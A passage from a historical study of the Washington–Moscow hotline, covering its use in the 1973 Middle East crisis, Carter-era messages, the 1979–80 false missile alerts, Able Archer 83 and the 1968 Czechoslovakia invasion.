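Egypt's change of position probably mattered at least as much, though standard accounts of the alert tend to neglect it. Soviet troops could hardly go to Egypt to enforce a ceasefire unless Egypt wanted them. The White House sent Sadat two messages through its secret channel to Cairo on the evening of 24 October. It told him in the first that it would veto a superpower force and that such a force would bring US–Soviet rivalry into the area. Kissinger says the second, sent at 11:55 p.m., was meant to get Cairo to withdraw its invitation to Moscow.

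By the next morning Egypt had dropped the request and was asking for an international force instead. Dobrynin had warned Moscow that Sadat would apparently prefer soldiers from neutral countries. Early that afternoon the Security Council passed Resolution 340, which created a force without troops from the five permanent members. Brezhnev's mild reply reached Washington after the vote. Sadat's decision had left him with little reason to intervene and a respectable way to stay out.

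The Americans ended the worldwide alert on 26 October. The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. to Send Observers* (1973) reported that Defence Secretary James Schlesinger said most units would stay ready until Soviet forces returned to normal.

### 26–27 October: supplies for the Third Army

The Third Army was still surrounded and running short of food, water and medicine. On the morning of 26 October it tried to break out, and Israeli forces drove it back. Sadat accused Israel of trying to force a surrender and threatened to open the supply lines himself.

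Brezhnev used the hotline again that night. His message began to arrive shortly after 9 p.m., about 4 a.m. in Moscow. He asked Nixon to use "effective and immediate influence" so that Israel would let Egyptian helicopters deliver food, blood and medical supplies. If Washington failed to do so, he would have "the most serious doubts" about its intentions. He made no threat, but he mentioned the alert for the first time, writing that it had surprised him and that if it was a means of pressure it would not "intimidate us".

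Simon and Simon, who build a theory of temporary trust on this case, argue that Brezhnev chose the hotline because he could count on its privacy. That motive is plausible, since Nixon had just described the letter of 24 October at a televised press conference. But the message did not stay private, because Kissinger sent a copy to Simcha Dinitz, the Israeli ambassador, to show him how urgent the situation was.

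Brezhnev's message gave Kissinger an extra argument for the heavy pressure he had already begun to put on Israel. Close to 9 p.m. he had warned Dinitz that if Israel did not resolve the crisis, "you will lose everything". At about 11 p.m. he said that unless Israel agreed by 8 a.m. to let non-military supplies through, the United States would join other members of the Security Council in taking up the matter. "You will not be permitted to destroy the army," he said, adding that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets would allow it.

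In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, the first of the two American replies, Nixon promised to raise the supplies with Israel urgently and to get an answer by late that afternoon. He agreed that UN observers should take up their positions quickly, and offered a few Americans for the UN team because Brezhnev wanted Soviet observers there. He also defended the alert, writing that Brezhnev's sentences about unilateral steps were "serious words and were taken seriously here in Washington". This was the first explanation of the alert sent over the hotline, and it came two days after US forces went on alert. Burr describes the reply as "polite and vague", which is fair except for the passage on the alert.

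Meir would not make a proposal of her own, even under Kissinger's deadline, and the way out of the siege came from Egypt. Kissinger had meanwhile suggested direct talks between Egyptian and Israeli officers. At 3:07 a.m. the Situation Room received a reply from Sadat's national security adviser, Hafez Ismail, accepting the talks on condition that one convoy of non-military supplies could reach the Third Army under UN and Red Cross supervision. Kissinger forwarded this to Israel, which agreed at 6:20.

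Nixon sent his second reply at 8:55 a.m., saying that Israel had agreed to a convoy and that the fighting was almost over. Simon and Simon count it as the last direct message between the leaders during the crisis. Scowcroft sent Dobrynin copies of both replies, which were delivered by hand at 10:30.

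## Uses known mainly from memoirs and lists, 1974–1991

The evidence on the hotline becomes very uneven after October 1973. Historians have the texts of some later messages, but for others they rely on memoirs or on references in other documents. A few supposed uses appear only on lists that give no source. There is no agreed count of uses. Simon and Simon refer to eleven known episodes during the Cold War. One popular list has ten entries up to 1991, but not all of them are among Simon and Simon's eleven.

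Neither government has published an official list of the hotline's uses. In a statement on the line's 25th anniversary, the White House called it an invaluable tool "used infrequently" but gave no dates or occasions (Reagan Library, 1988). Filed copies of letters and hotline messages also look much the same and do not always show how they were sent. Writers disagree about what to count as a use, since one crisis can produce twenty messages and an exchange of courtesies between operators may or may not qualify.

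These are the reported uses from 1963 to 1991, including the doubtful ones:

| Date | Occasion | Who wrote first | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | Kennedy assassination | Not stated | Lists only |
| Before 1967 | New Year greetings | Not stated | Later histories |
| June 1967 | Six-Day War | Kosygin | Message texts |
| December 1968 | Apollo 8 | Not stated | Popular list only |
| December 1971 | Indo-Pakistani war | Nixon | Message texts |
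| October 1973 | Middle East war | Brezhnev | Message texts, some only summarised |
| 1974 | Turkish invasion of Cyprus | Not stated | Popular list only |
| March 1977 | Arms talks | Carter | Message text; memoir for the channel |
| October 1978 | Fighting in Lebanon | Carter | Message texts |
| February 1979 | Chinese attack on Vietnam | Carter | Message texts |
| September 1979 | Soviet brigade in Cuba | Carter | Message texts; one possible message missing |
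| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Carter | Message texts |
| December 1980 | Threat to Poland | Carter | One text in the Carter Library; one possible message missing |
| 1981 | Threat to Poland | Not stated | Popular list only |
| June 1982 | Israeli invasion of Lebanon | Brezhnev | Message texts |
| 1981–1989 | Other uses under Reagan | Not stated | General statements only |
| 1991 | Gulf War | Not stated | Popular list only |

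Ten of these episodes are supported by actual messages: the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973, six occasions under President Jimmy Carter, and Lebanon in 1982. Adding any one of the episodes with weaker evidence, such as Cyprus, would bring the total to Simon and Simon's count of eleven. The ten episodes contain 43 messages, or 45 if Carter sent two more that nobody has found. Twenty of the messages date from one week in 1967. The popular list includes a flight around the Moon but leaves out four of Carter's six occasions.

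### Kennedy, Apollo 8 and Cyprus

The Arms Control Association writes that the United States first used the hotline when Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November 1963, but it names no sender and quotes no text. The association also writes that neither side tried to bring about a ceasefire in 1967, which the messages of that June disprove, so its unsupported claim about 1963 is weak evidence. Michael Bohn, a former director of the White House Situation Room, told AP in 2013 that the first use in a crisis was Kosygin's message of 5 June 1967.

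McNamara was secretary of defence when Kennedy died but did not learn where the American terminal was until June 1967, which is further evidence against an earlier use. A message from one leader to another is unlikely, but operators may have passed on news of the assassination in a test or service note, which would explain the story.

There is better evidence for the New Year greetings, but they were courtesies unrelated to any dispute. According to the popular list, the hotline carried news of the progress of Apollo 8, the first crewed flight around the Moon, in December 1968. According to Simon and Simon, the leaders did not use the hotline between 1967 and 1971. Both statements could be true if the operators exchanged the news among themselves.

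The entry for Cyprus is harder to dismiss, because it concerns a real crisis. Turkey invaded the island in July 1974, after Greece's military government backed a coup there. Nixon was still president then, and Bohn told AP that he had documented uses of the line by Nixon, Carter and Reagan. But for Nixon, he may have meant only the messages of 1971 and 1973. Without a text or even a sender, nobody can say whether there was a message about Cyprus or, if there was, whether it was a warning, a protest or a proposal.

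### March 1977: an arms-control letter

Carter took office in January 1977 wanting deeper cuts in nuclear weapons than his predecessor, Gerald Ford, had agreed with Brezhnev at Vladivostok. That agreement was meant to be the basis of SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. On 25 February Brezhnev sent Carter an angry letter through ordinary channels. He accused Carter of knowingly making unacceptable proposals and objected to American criticism of the Soviet record on human rights.

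Carter answered over the hotline on 4 March. *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, Simon and Simon's study of all Carter's exchanges with Brezhnev on the line, describes the message as calm and hopeful. Carter objected to Brezhnev's harsh tone, asked for his ideas and said he was determined to reach a result that suited both countries. He had toned the message down on the advice of Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state.

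The use of the hotline for Carter's 1977 letter to Brezhnev is known mainly from recollection. Carter's handwritten instruction on the letter, quoted in the archival notes to the State Department's *January–May 1977*, is "O.K. to transmit as amended", which doesn't specify a channel. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that sending it by hotline was "a novel departure". According to a Soviet record of Carter (1977), in *Letter, President Carter to Secretary Brezhnev*, Brzezinski also handed the text to the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, the next morning, much as Kissinger had sent Vorontsov a copy of Nixon's message in 1971.

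This was a negotiating letter, and Carter knew it was unusual. On 12 January, before he took office, officials had described the hotline to him as an emergency instrument, and the letter did not meet the established criteria for messages. According to Simon and Simon, it alarmed the Soviets, who took any use of the line very seriously. They asked the White House privately and indirectly not to use the line this way again. Bohn writes that they considered non-emergency business "an improper use of the link". This view was stricter than what Kosygin had told Johnson at Glassboro ten years earlier.

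Brezhnev replied through Dobrynin rather than over the hotline. Dobrynin recorded in his copy of the letter that he took it to Vance on 16 March (Brezhnev 1977, *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*). Simon and Simon see the choice of channel as a quiet reminder that arms talks belonged there. Brezhnev may also have used it out of habit, since the correspondence had begun there.

Brezhnev's second letter was more businesslike than his first, so the message had some effect on tone, but it had no visible effect on the negotiation. When Vance brought the American proposals to Moscow at the end of March, Brezhnev rejected them as "unconstructive and one-sided" and offered nothing in their place.

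### October 1978: asking for help in Lebanon

Carter's second use of the line may have been his most productive, though the popular list omits it. At the end of September 1978, fighting between Syrian troops and Lebanese Christian militias around Beirut became the heaviest since the civil war of 1975–76. Syria was a Soviet ally, and Israel was arming the militias and hinting that it might intervene. Vance gave Carter a list of twelve options, and Carter's reaction, since published by the State Department, was "There don't seem to be any really good ideas."

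On 4 October the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed a ceasefire. Carter backed it and wrote to Brezhnev over the hotline the next day, asking him to help restrain Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad. Carter admitted that the United States had little influence there. Brezhnev replied on 6 October that all sides must stop fighting at once, and asked Carter to restrain Israel. The UN Security Council called for a ceasefire that day, and Syria declared one on 7 October.

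Assad was Brezhnev's guest in Moscow when Carter's hotline appeal about him arrived, and an American diplomat delivered a separate letter from Carter to Assad in the Kremlin on the morning of 6 October. It is therefore plausible that the hotline message helped. But France, the UN and Vance, who warned Israel against intervening, were also working towards a ceasefire that week, and there is no record of what Brezhnev told Assad. Carter wanted a ceasefire, and he asked for something Brezhnev was willing to give.

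### February 1979: a reassurance left out

On 17 February 1979 China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally that had recently invaded Cambodia. The Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, had visited Washington weeks before, and Carter feared that Moscow would suspect him of approving the attack. According to the State Department's *Record of a National Security Council Meeting*, Vance asked whether the American text should go to Brezhnev as a message from the president. Carter said he wanted it to, because that would show that "we have not colluded".

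This was close to the hotline's original purpose. But Carter did not mention collusion in *Message From President Carter to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*. He wrote that he had objected to the Chinese attack and urged China to withdraw. He also blamed Vietnam, reminded Brezhnev of earlier American warnings, and asked him not to send military or naval units to Vietnamese bases such as Cam Ranh Bay. His advisers had removed a provocative phrase that extended the blame to Vietnam's "supporters". Charles Duncan, the deputy secretary of defence, saw no need to "poke our finger in Moscow's eye".

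Brezhnev answered the next day. *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* contains the translation, which Brzezinski forwarded to Carter. Brezhnev welcomed the American objection to China's attack and asked Carter to condemn it publicly. He did not see why anyone should ask Moscow for restraint, since China was the aggressor. He also asked whether it was "a simple coincidence" that the attack had come soon after Deng's visit.

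Carter's message therefore did not remove the suspicion that had led him to write. A plain denial might not have worked either, since Brezhnev could not have checked it. The Soviet Union did not attack China, but nothing in Brezhnev's reply suggests that Carter's appeal was the reason.

### September 1979: the brigade in Cuba

In the late summer of 1979, American officials announced that they had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. It had been there since 1962. Carter's advisers told him that the problem was an oversight by American intelligence, not a Soviet deception. But by then the affair had become a political test for Carter, who was unpopular and needed Congress to approve SALT II.

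On 25 September Carter sent a friendly message over the hotline in support of a proposal that Vance had given to Gromyko. He wrote of "a solution through joint accommodation" and insisted that the matter was a real concern, not an "artificial creation". According to Simon and Simon, he wanted the brigade to leave. Brezhnev refused two days later, writing that the Soviet Union had a training centre in Cuba and that it "will exist".

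The Politburo's discussion of the reply may also refer to a missing message. On 27 September Brezhnev complained to his colleagues that "last night Carter once again appealed to us via the hotline" about a story the Americans had dreamed up. "Last night" fits a second message, sent on the 26th, better than the known one of the 25th. Simon and Simon have looked for it in the Carter Library but have not found it.

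Carter used the hotline to try to advance a negotiation, but he failed. Using it may have made a quiet compromise harder. By sending a message on an emergency line, Carter showed Moscow that he was treating the brigade as a crisis, when Brezhnev's main complaint was that there was no crisis.

### December 1979: the protest over Afghanistan

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in large numbers at the end of December 1979. The Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, was overthrown and killed on 27 December. The Soviet government told the American ambassador, Thomas Watson, that its troops had come at the request of the Afghan leadership.

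Alpha History's *Carter protests Soviet invasion Afghanistan 1979* prints the opening of Carter's response. There he called the invasion "a clear threat to the peace", said it could mark a lasting turning point in relations, and rejected the explanation given to Watson. In the rest of the message he demanded a prompt withdrawal and warned that relations would otherwise suffer throughout the world. He had told his advisers he wanted a message "with no holds barred", and later called it the sharpest of his presidency.

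UPI (1979) dates the message to Friday 28 December, while Brezhnev and most later writers give the 29th. Both dates can be right, because Moscow was eight hours ahead of Washington in winter, so a message sent from Washington on Friday evening would have arrived in Moscow on Saturday.

The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979), a kind of Soviet document missing for the June 1967 exchange, shows the Politburo approving Brezhnev's draft and ordering it sent through the direct channel. In this case, at least, the Soviet message was a collective decision. In the draft, Brezhnev repeated that Afghanistan had asked for troops and said the matter concerned only the Soviet Union and Afghanistan. He complained of Carter's "immoderate tone" and promised to withdraw the troops once the reasons for the request no longer existed.

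The message that reached Washington included at least one passage missing from the published translation of the draft. In that passage, Brezhnev asked whether Carter had consulted Moscow before massing warships near Iran. Either the translation leaves the passage out or someone added it after the Politburo had approved the text. Next to the claim about an Afghan request, Carter wrote that the leaders who had supposedly made it "were assassinated".

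Carter's message was a protest and a threat. It did not change Soviet policy, and it did not stay private. UPI had the main points on Saturday, because Carter had made his views known to reporters at a White House lunch on condition that they not name their sources. On 31 December he said on television that Brezhnev was "not telling the facts accurately". By then the message was partly a public statement to show Americans and their allies how seriously he took the invasion.

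That may explain why Carter used the hotline at all. Soviet troops were already in Kabul, and Watson or Dobrynin could have delivered the same message a few hours later. Using the hotline added emphasis, as it had for Kissinger in 1971.

### December 1980: a warning about Poland

A year later Carter feared a second Soviet invasion, this time of Poland. Strikes there had produced an independent trade union, Solidarity, and Soviet troops were gathering on the border. On 2 December the CIA issued an alert about growing Soviet pressure, according to Przystanek Historia's *Deterrence through publicising The historical context of the American diplomacy*. Carter, who had lost the election a month before, was warning European governments and even China and India.

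Brzezinski proposed using the hotline to deter Moscow from intervening in Poland. He argued that "we had used the hotline before in non-crisis situations", so the arms-control letter of 1977 had become a precedent. On 3 December Carter sent Brezhnev a 134-word message, assuring him that the United States would not exploit the crisis or threaten legitimate Soviet security interests. Carter also wrote that the Poles should settle their own affairs, that relations would suffer badly if the Soviet Union used force, and that a public statement was coming. In that statement, which the State Department quotes, the White House warned that foreign intervention in Poland would have "most negative consequences" for East–West relations.

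Combining reassurance with a warning made sense, since Moscow might have invaded partly out of fear that the West would profit from Polish unrest. Soviet forces did not invade, but Carter had also given the same warning in public and through other governments, so nobody can tell how much effect the hotline message had.

Brezhnev never replied. Simon and Simon argue that he had answered Carter until then only to keep the hotline in working order, and ignored him now because an outgoing president no longer mattered. That is possible, but a short notice of a public statement hardly required an answer, and Brezhnev had little to gain by discussing his plans for Poland. References in other documents suggest that Carter sent a second message on 7 December, but its text has not been found.

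The popular list dates the use of the hotline over Poland to 1981. This could be the same episode with the wrong year, or a separate message sent after Poland's government declared martial law that December.

### June 1982: Brezhnev writes about Lebanon

Israel invaded Lebanon on 6 June 1982 to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and soon clashed with Syrian forces there. This time the Soviet leader wrote first, and operators in Moscow transmitted his message between 4:02 and 4:16 a.m. Washington time on 9 June.

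Brezhnev, in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan*, asked Reagan to make Israel stop. He wrote that the fighting was close to the Soviet Union's southern borders, in a region "where we have no shortage of friends", and that the consequences "may prove unpredictable". Like Kosygin in his ultimatum of June 1967, Brezhnev was asking an American president to restrain Israel and hinting at what might happen otherwise. But his message was milder, because he set no deadline and did not mention military action.

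Reagan, who was travelling in Europe, replied the same day. A note in the State Department's *Soviet Union, January 1981–January 1983* times the transmission at 2:20 p.m. in Washington, ten hours after Brezhnev's message. Brezhnev wrote again on 10 June. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Haig to President Reagan* described this second message as moderate and without "any hint of threat or bluster", even though Syria had suffered heavy losses since the first. Haig found it striking how little Moscow had done for Syria. It had not mounted a major resupply effort or dramatically changed the readiness of its forces.

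Reagan was meanwhile pressing the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, for a ceasefire, and Israel announced one on 11 June. JTA's *Reagan Sends Begin Message Asking Immediate Cease Fire Israeli Withdrawal from Lebanon* reports that Israeli analysts thought Soviet pressure was behind the American demand. They thought Reagan wanted the fighting over before an expected meeting with Brezhnev, which never took place. A White House spokesman acknowledged contact with the Soviet government, but American officials denied that Reagan had "personally consulted" Brezhnev before writing to Begin, which could be true even if Reagan had read Brezhnev's message first.

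Of all the uses after 1973, this one came closest to preventing a clash between the superpowers. The timing is consistent with Brezhnev's message adding to the pressure on Reagan, and therefore on Begin. But Reagan also had his own reasons to stop a war that could spread to Syria, and the published papers do not show which mattered more.

Both leaders then went back to slower channels. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* contains Reagan's answer to the second message, which an American diplomat delivered to the Soviet foreign ministry on 13 June. Reagan asked Brezhnev to restrain Syria and the PLO, and denied that Washington had known of the invasion in advance. Dobrynin later brought the State Department a letter from Brezhnev warning against sending US Marines to Beirut, according to JTA's *Brezhnev's Warning to Reagan Against U.S. Troops in Lebanon*.

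### The later Reagan years and the Gulf War

The Arms Control Association writes that the two governments used the hotline "several more times" under Reagan, but does not say when or about what. Some of these uses may have concerned Lebanon. Records of others may still be in closed files, particularly since the 1985 directive restricted copies so tightly.

The last Cold War entry in the popular list is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. The entry again gives no sender or text. Bohn told AP that in the early 1990s, under President George H. W. Bush, the leaders began to prefer telephone calls to written messages. The entry may therefore refer to calls between Bush and the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, rather than to the written link.

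### Greiner's claim

The German historian Bernd Greiner lists far fewer uses. In DW's *Ukraine war* (2023), he says that the two sides activated the teleprinter link a few times for testing but "did not resort to it in any acute decision-making situations". According to the article, the leaders used the telephone instead in 1967 and 1973.

The messages of 10 June 1967 disprove this, since Johnson and his advisers were deciding how to answer a Soviet threat of military action while the texts came in. The claim fits October 1973 better, because Brezhnev's threat did reach Washington by telephone. But Dobrynin rather than Brezhnev made the call, and the leaders used the hotline both before and after it.

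Greiner is more accurate about the years after 1973. Simon and Simon conclude that none of the six occasions on which Carter used the hotline was a superpower emergency. When he protested over Afghanistan, Moscow had already carried out the decision he was objecting to. June 1982 was the only time in this period that a message arrived while its recipient still had an urgent choice to make about a war that might draw in both countries.

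## Accidents, false alarms and crises without hotline messages

None of the ten documented hotline episodes began with a false missile warning, a stray weapon or an unauthorised launch, the dangers that most concerned the negotiators in 1963. The closest was Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, in which he explained why American warplanes were flying towards Egypt. False warnings did occur, as did crises in which the leaders might have been expected to use the hotline, but they responded in other ways.

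Proving that nobody used the hotline is harder than proving that somebody did. Under the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985), only the president could disclose its use, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it went unused. The lack of any recorded message is stronger evidence when the surrounding papers survive and show how the two governments did communicate. Historians have such papers for the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and for the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, but not for the tense autumn of 1983.

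### The 1971 accidents agreement and its secret codes

On 30 September 1971, the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline and signed a separate agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Both agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where separate special working groups dealt with nuclear incidents and the hotline. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It would notify the other immediately if a risk of war arose from an unexplained nuclear incident or from unidentified objects on its early-warning systems. It would also give advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Both would use the hotline for urgent communication "in situations requiring prompt clarification".

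The 1963 memorandum did not define "emergency", so this agreement was the first to name occasions for using the line. But it still left the main judgement, whether there was a risk of war, to the government that saw the warning.

Five years later the two sides agreed on a faster way to alert each other. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) includes the text of the protocol, which they signed in Geneva on 30 September 1976 and which took effect on 30 March 1977. The sender could transmit a code word and a number instead of drafting a message, because each side already held the full text that the number stood for.

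| Code | Situation |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have detonated a nuclear weapon |
| ATOM 222 | Missile-warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent an unarmed missile off course, beyond the sender's territory |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants the other side to clarify its actions |
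| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred and the other side might misread the sender's actions |

A government that received code 222, 333 or 555 had to reply urgently with any relevant information it had. For the other three codes, it would send what it thought necessary. The protocol seems to have been entirely secret until the Carter Library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Neither government is known to have sent any of the codes.

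### The false warning of 9 November 1979

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, woke him with a call to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles at the United States. Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling him. Odom rang back and reported 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this story as Brzezinski later told it to Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff.

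The warning came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watched for missile attacks. Technicians there had been testing a computer with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live warning display. Engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. During the alert, ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

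NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. Their account is hard to reconcile with Odom's second call, and Gates's version is second-hand. But by either account, the alarm was over before anyone told Carter.

The main reason no hotline message was sent is probably that officers settled the alarm before the president heard of it. Code 222 had been in force for two and a half years and fitted the situation almost exactly, but every outgoing hotline message needed the president's approval. The national security adviser could pass on that approval but could not give it.

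The line might not have helped much even if Carter had been awake. The Pentagon estimated in its 1977 paper that a message of two or three sentences could leave for Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, and that translating an incoming official message took about ten. Even if the Soviets had answered instantly, a question and a reply in ordinary text would have taken about twenty minutes. American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack, but the warning could be as short as three minutes for missiles launched from submarines off the coast. Five weeks earlier, on 3 October, a warning system had indicated a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski afterwards that the alert had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

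Carter would also have learned little by asking Moscow over the hotline, because the Soviet government would have denied launching missiles whether or not it had. Comparing the computer display with data from the radars and satellites gave a better answer sooner.

Sending a message might also have been dangerous. Moscow would have learned from code 222 that the Americans had warning of a possible attack, and Soviet commanders would have had reason to prepare for one. This is conjecture, but Carter's arms-control letter of 1977 had alarmed the Soviets merely because it came over the hotline. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon about a similar danger, that Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and start a "chain reaction". An unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

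### An explanation 25 days late

Washington sent Moscow no explanation, even once the alarm was over and a message would have been easier to send. American aircraft had taken off for no visible reason, and the negotiators had written code 666 for cases in which a government's own actions might look threatening. The Soviet leaders apparently had to rely on the American press, though their intelligence services may have noticed something earlier.

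On 14 November Brezhnev wrote to Carter through Dobrynin that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be "no errors in such matters". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed the top American leaders at the time. It was natural for him to use the embassy rather than the hotline, because the incident was already five days old.

The administration then argued for more than two weeks about how to answer. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, saw nothing sinister in the complaint. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he suggested that Americans would also be concerned if a false alert in the Soviet Union had sent up a dozen planes. He also warned that such alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency" about handling them. He thought the Pentagon's proposed reply was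 insulting, but Vance approved it by accident and did not want to reopen the matter.

On 28 November the State Department briefed America's NATO allies on the incident, in case Moscow used it to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. On 4 December, 25 days after the alarm, a middle-ranking American official gave a diplomat at the Soviet embassy the reply to Brezhnev's message. In it, the United States called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". The Soviets replied that they had written out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

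The White House had a fast link to Moscow and a secret procedure for this kind of incident, but officials were more concerned with denying the Soviets a propaganda point than with reassuring them, so a faster link would not have helped.

Three more false alerts followed in 1980, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. The Pentagon blamed the June alerts on a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD's routine messages normally showed "000" missiles, but the computer replaced some of the zeros with twos, so commanders saw reports of first 2 and then 200 incoming submarine missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Again other sensors showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert.

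Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause a false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that jumpy officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse in a political crisis, or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time.

Gromyko raised the June alerts in person with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Dobrynin did so with the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, on 16 June. Muskie assured him that human judgement would prevent a false signal from creating any danger of war. The National Security Archive's documents cover both sides' reactions to the 1979 and 1980 alerts in some detail but include no hotline message. If a leader had sent one, officials arguing over how to answer Brezhnev would almost certainly have mentioned it.

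### Able Archer: a fear Washington did not see

Leaders also do not use a hotline when they do not know that the other side is afraid. In November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that Soviet observers misread NATO's communications as signs of readiness for a real strike, and that Soviet forces raised their own readiness. According to the National Security Archive (2018), senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year, to varying degrees.

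American leaders did not know how deep this fear went, and US intelligence did not examine it thoroughly until 1990. Reagan could hardly have sent reassurance about a danger he had not recognised. Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, could have asked him what the exercise meant, but a government that expects a surprise attack has some reason to hide its suspicions and preparations. Andropov had already given a more general warning in person. In June, according to the National Security Archive, he told the visiting American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were moving towards a "dangerous 'red line'" of nuclear war through "miscalculation".

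On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the alert to his superiors. As in Washington in 1979, one man's judgement ended the alarm before it reached anyone who could have used the hotline.

No known hotline message dates from these weeks, but that is only weak evidence that none was sent. The Arms Control Association mentions undated uses under Reagan, which could include one from this period, and the files on 1983 are far from complete. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reports that the State Department removed 15 pages about the exercise from an already published FRUS volume without public notice. The archive has republished the missing pages.

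### August 1968: Dobrynin comes to the White House

The invasion of Czechoslovakia is a much clearer case, because the Soviet leaders did want to reassure Johnson and chose to send a person rather than a hotline message. The Czechoslovak Communist Party under Alexander Dubček had relaxed censorship and begun political reforms. On the night of 20 August 1968, the Soviet Union and its allies sent in troops to stop the reforms.

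At 7:05 that evening in Washington, after the invasion had begun, Dobrynin telephoned Walt Rostow. He said he was translating a message from Moscow and had instructions to give it to the president orally. *Time* magazine ranked such a delivery "just below the hot line in urgency".

The papers published with the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State* (1968) include a record of the meeting, which an editor corrected against the tape. Johnson received Dobrynin at 8:15 in the Cabinet Room. He talked about his haircut and a film of his meeting with Kosygin at Glassboro, and offered the ambassador a Fresca. Dobrynin then read out the message. Kosygin told the president that Czechoslovakia's government had asked for military help and that Soviet units had orders to enter the country. He said this did not affect the "state interests" of the United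 States and should not harm Soviet-American relations.

Johnson, who was hard of hearing, had missed a word or two. The paper in Dobrynin's hand was not in English, so Rostow had to summarise it. Johnson promised an answer after he had seen Rusk in the morning. He then went back to discussing the joint announcement, planned for ten o'clock the next day, that he would visit the Soviet Union.

A hotline message would have given Johnson the exact words and a professional translation that he could read twice. Kosygin's reasons for choosing Dobrynin are not on record. One likely reason is that he did not want Johnson to see the invasion as a quarrel between the superpowers, which a message on the emergency line would have suggested. Dobrynin could also watch Johnson's reaction and report back.

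By 10:15 Johnson had called the National Security Council together. He now described the invasion as aggression, and he and his advisers decided to drop the announcement. They saw no military option. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States did not have the forces for one. Vice President Hubert Humphrey said, "All you can do is snort and talk." At about 11:30 Rusk called Dobrynin in and told him that the US government could not understand the supposed request for help, because Prague radio was reporting that the troops had entered without the knowledge of Czechoslovakia's leaders.

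The two governments exchanged a message and a reply through one ambassador in less than four and a half hours. A White House spokesman said that night that Johnson had not used the hotline, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Both Seem Anxious To Avoid Confrontation*. His statement covered only the first night and the American side. But the published notes of the next three days contain no hotline message either, and Simon and Simon found that the leaders did not use the line between 1967 and 1971. It is fairly safe to conclude that they did not use it over Czechoslovakia.

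Johnson and Kosygin had little need for the hotline during the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Kosygin knew that Johnson would not go to war over it, and neither leader had to make a decision that depended on hearing from the other within minutes. The invasion was a major political crisis, but it brought little risk of the inadvertent war that the hotline existed to prevent.

### Centres for routine notices

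In many of these cases, people other than the leaders needed information quickly. After Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people, US intelligence soon concluded that the Soviets had not realised it was a civilian aircraft, according to *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* (Los Angeles Times). The governments responded with a link for civil aviation. *Airline hot line* (The Press, 1986) describes a new line from Tokyo to Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, which would connect with an existing line from Tokyo to Anchorage.

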